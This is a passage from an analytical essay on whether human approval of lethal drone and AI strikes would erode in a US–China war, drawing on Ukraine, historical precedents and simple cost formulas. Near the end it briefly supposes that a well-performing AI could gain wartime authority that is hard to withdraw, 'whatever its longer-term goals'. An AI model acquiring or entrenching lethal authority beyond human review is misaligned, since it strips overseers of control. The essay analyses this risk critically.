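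Soldiers' attitudes fit this explanation. Asked about the risk of new technology failing at the front, one told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukrainian commanders did resist some drones at first, but those were cheap, piloted drones that they considered too low-tech. Neither attitude has much to do with keeping a human in charge.

Ukraine found ways to beat jamming without giving drones more discretion. A growing number of its drones are connected to their pilots by a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. The cable keeps a person in control, but units adopted it because it worked against jamming.

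The technical limits have been loosening. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in October that both sides were using AI-powered drones, and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) explains why jamming may lose its effect as AI guidance spreads. The headline of *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026), an Austrian newspaper report from November, calls this a turning point.

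In some attacks, pilots already depend on AI software to find the target. In *Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report on Ukraine's forces, Мартищенко quotes an enthusiastic description of AI that spots a target a kilometre away and marks it with a box, possibly before the pilot has seen it. A pilot who steers into the box has formal authority over an attack on a target that the software found.

Russia may have gone further. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that a drone selected its own target and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found a small AI computer in the wreckage, with readable code for recognising objects. The code is good evidence of what the drone could recognise, but weaker evidence that no pilot was watching at the end of the flight. Still, this attack and Russia's deployment of the V2U drone in 2025 suggest that the Russian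 military is not holding back on principle.

The clearest sign of reluctance would be units refusing to use a drone that chose targets as well as a good pilot and cost about as much as a piloted drone. No such case from Ukraine is well documented. So far, the war is strong evidence that technical limits keep humans involved, but very weak evidence that anything else would if those limits were removed.

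### What a war between great powers would push towards

A war between the United States and China would put at least four kinds of pressure on human approval.

**Lost communications.** Both sides would jam radio links and attack satellites. Fibre-optic cable helps over a few dozen kilometres, but not across the distances of the western Pacific. Suppose that a piloted drone destroys its target with probability h when its link works, that jamming cuts the link with probability j, and that an autonomous drone destroys a proper target with probability a. Leaving mistakes aside, autonomy does better when

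a > (1 − j) × h

If h is 0.7 and a is 0.35 (invented but plausible values), the autonomous drone is half as good as a pilot with a working link, but it does better overall once jamming defeats more than half of the piloted flights.

As software speeds up the other steps in a strike, an officer's approval can look like the main obstacle even if it takes no longer than before. Suppose it takes twenty minutes to find, approve and strike a target, and approval takes five of them. Dropping the approval would save a quarter of the time. If software cuts the other fifteen minutes to two, dropping it would save more than two-thirds.

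Heavy losses give commanders a practical reason to send machines instead of people, and they change what people find acceptable. A submarine officer who had been at Pearl Harbor later asked who could have had moral qualms after the carnage there. Objections to machines that kill might fade similarly after the loss of an aircraft carrier with thousands aboard.

Militaries may run short of drone operators. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. The US Army's new attack-drone course lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while the Army hopes to make and buy millions of drones within two or three years. A force with far more drones than skilled pilots could leave the extra drones unused or let them fly themselves.

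### What would push back

Fear of friendly fire is the most reliable counterweight, because it appeals to commanders' own interests. Steckler reports that it is already common in Ukraine, where hundreds of systems crowd the front line. Let f be the chance that an autonomous drone attacks friendly troops or civilians, and C the harm of such a mistake, measured in enemy targets destroyed. If pilots make no such mistakes, autonomy is worthwhile only when

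a − f × C > (1 − j) × h

If 3% of flights end in such a mistake, and the commander judges that each one cancels out the benefit of destroying ten targets, jamming would have to defeat about 93% of piloted flights, up from 50%, before autonomy was worth using. Even a small error rate can therefore make piloted flights the better choice under heavy jamming.

But this depends on who is nearby. Over open ocean with no friendly ships, f falls close to zero and the threshold drops back towards half. Commanders would probably handle autonomous weapons much as Allied airmen handled the Mark 24, releasing them only where there was nobody else to hit. That limit is sensible, but it would still allow very wide authority in a Pacific war, where much of the sea is empty.

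Deception is another reason for caution. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoy weapons, false bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat, and China is reportedly training troops to exploit the weaknesses of AI systems. A trick that fools widely used software could fool every drone that runs it, while a trick that fools one human pilot may not fool another. But deception mostly makes the attacker waste weapons, and a side with plenty of cheap drones might accept the waste.

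The risk of escalation gives political leaders the strongest reason to withhold authority from AI. A drone hunting for radars might destroy one that China uses to watch for nuclear attack, and Chinese leaders could not be sure that it was a machine's mistake. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* quotes an analyst who warned as early as the 1980s about "destruction-entrusted automatic devices" for missile defence and nuclear response. Steckler expects that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines would lower the threshold for using force and start a race to the bottom between adversaries.

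Commanders also want control because they need to save weapons for the main attack, change the plan, and stop when a ceasefire begins. They can do none of this with a swarm that is out of contact. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations forces, told senators that AI was "not a replacement for human decision-making".

These counterweights apply mainly to weapons. They are much weaker at headquarters, where software that assigns targets stays connected to the staff. Officers there could keep formal authority while effective authority moved to the software.

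### How much would total war change?

Steckler judges that total war with an equal would reduce most barriers to military AI, but not all. He bases this partly on history. Washington set up the War Production Board, with sweeping power over industry, within weeks of Pearl Harbor. He expects testing to speed up but not vanish, since no commander wants equipment that puts his own troops in too much danger. He thinks this would favour fielding large numbers of cheap drones with human pilots over waiting for sophisticated autonomous ones.

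He also warns against expecting too much from urgency. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. In Iraq, hundreds of Americans died because vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs arrived years late, despite commanders' urgent requests. In his view, what a military has built and trained with before the war will matter far more than what it improvises.

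Zhuiko's account of Ukraine challenges Steckler and Rosen's view. If an army can reorganise itself around a new weapon in two years under fire, they may be underestimating how much a great power could change in a long war. The United States has far more money and better AI companies than Ukraine had in 2022. But it has less experience of this kind of fighting, and it may have less time, since a war over Taiwan could be decided in weeks.

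Lindsay challenges him from the other side. Because war tends to destroy the data and stable conditions that AI needs, he expects militaries to use AI mostly in settings that already resemble a well-run bureaucracy, including long, limited conflicts. If he is right, handing decisions to AI would work worst in total war, and commanders would quickly find that out. This is the best argument for premise 3, because it doesn't rely on anyone obeying a rule. Its weak point is that a long war also produces data. Ukraine sends up roughly 9,000 drones a day, and engineers need video like theirs to train better drones.

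The table sets out how the main restraints would probably fare in a war between great powers. The timings are rough judgments based on the cases above.

| Restraint | How fast it weakens | Who can lift it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Compliance can weaken within hours, though the text stays the same | Commanders and governments, in practice | Courts after the war, which may be lenient if both sides broke the rule |
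| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Days | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, by a waiver for urgent need | Testing and legal review |
| Slow buying and testing | Weeks for money and paperwork, a year or more for complicated weapons | Congress and the Pentagon | Shortages of parts and factories, and a minimum of reliability |
| Service culture | Months to two years, faster after defeats | Nobody, by order | Some officers' belief that a person should decide to kill |
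| Career interests | Months | Service leaders, by replacing and promoting people | Ambition, which now favours whatever seems to be winning |
| Distrust of the machine | Depends on how it performs, and may grow after friendly fire | Nobody, by order | Reluctance where its mistakes kill the unit's own people |
| Fear of nuclear escalation | May not weaken at all | Heads of government | Tight control near nuclear forces, with exceptions if leaders fear losing contact |

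The restraints that last longest are those that depend on consequences the military itself would suffer. Militaries abandon rules and procedures much sooner. An AI that performed well, kept clear of friendly troops and stayed away from nuclear forces would trigger few of the lasting restraints, whatever its longer-term goals.

### Whether the authority is taken back afterwards

Emergency authority is worrying because governments don't reliably withdraw it when the emergency ends, though sometimes they do. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, within three months of Japan's surrender. Gas is a more striking example. Armies used it heavily from 1915 to 1918, but governments then banned it, and the ban mostly held on the battlefields of the Second World War.

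In other cases the authority stayed. Truman declared a national emergency over the Korean War in December 1950, and the special powers that came with it lasted until 1978, twenty-five years after the fighting stopped. The advance authority Eisenhower gave commanders to use nuclear weapons also outlasted his presidency. But governments tightened nuclear control in other ways. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Authority over a weapon can therefore shrink, at least when leaders are afraid enough of an accident.

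The submarine rule formally survived, but Nimitz said during the Nuremberg trials that the United States would probably fight the same way in a future naval war. A 1994 manual by legal and naval experts repeats the duty to stop and search merchant ships, but allows attacks on enemy ones that carry serious weapons, sail in a convoy or otherwise help the war effort. Holwitt doubts that a modern submarine captain would give up the advantage of hiding to obey the remaining restrictions.

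The homing torpedo is the closest parallel to AI, and nobody took back its authority. According to the Naval Submarine League, all but one of the new torpedoes that the US Navy has brought into service since 1944 were homing torpedoes, and people guided the exception by wire.

Wartime authority seems to end most easily when it is expensive to keep, when powerful people want it gone, or when the weapon was never very useful. The War Production Board, for example, got in the way of businesses that wanted to make cars and refrigerators again. The authority of an AI that had helped to win a war would be much harder to end. The AI would be cheap to keep running, its supporters would have been promoted, and most of the analysts and planners whose work it had taken over would have left.
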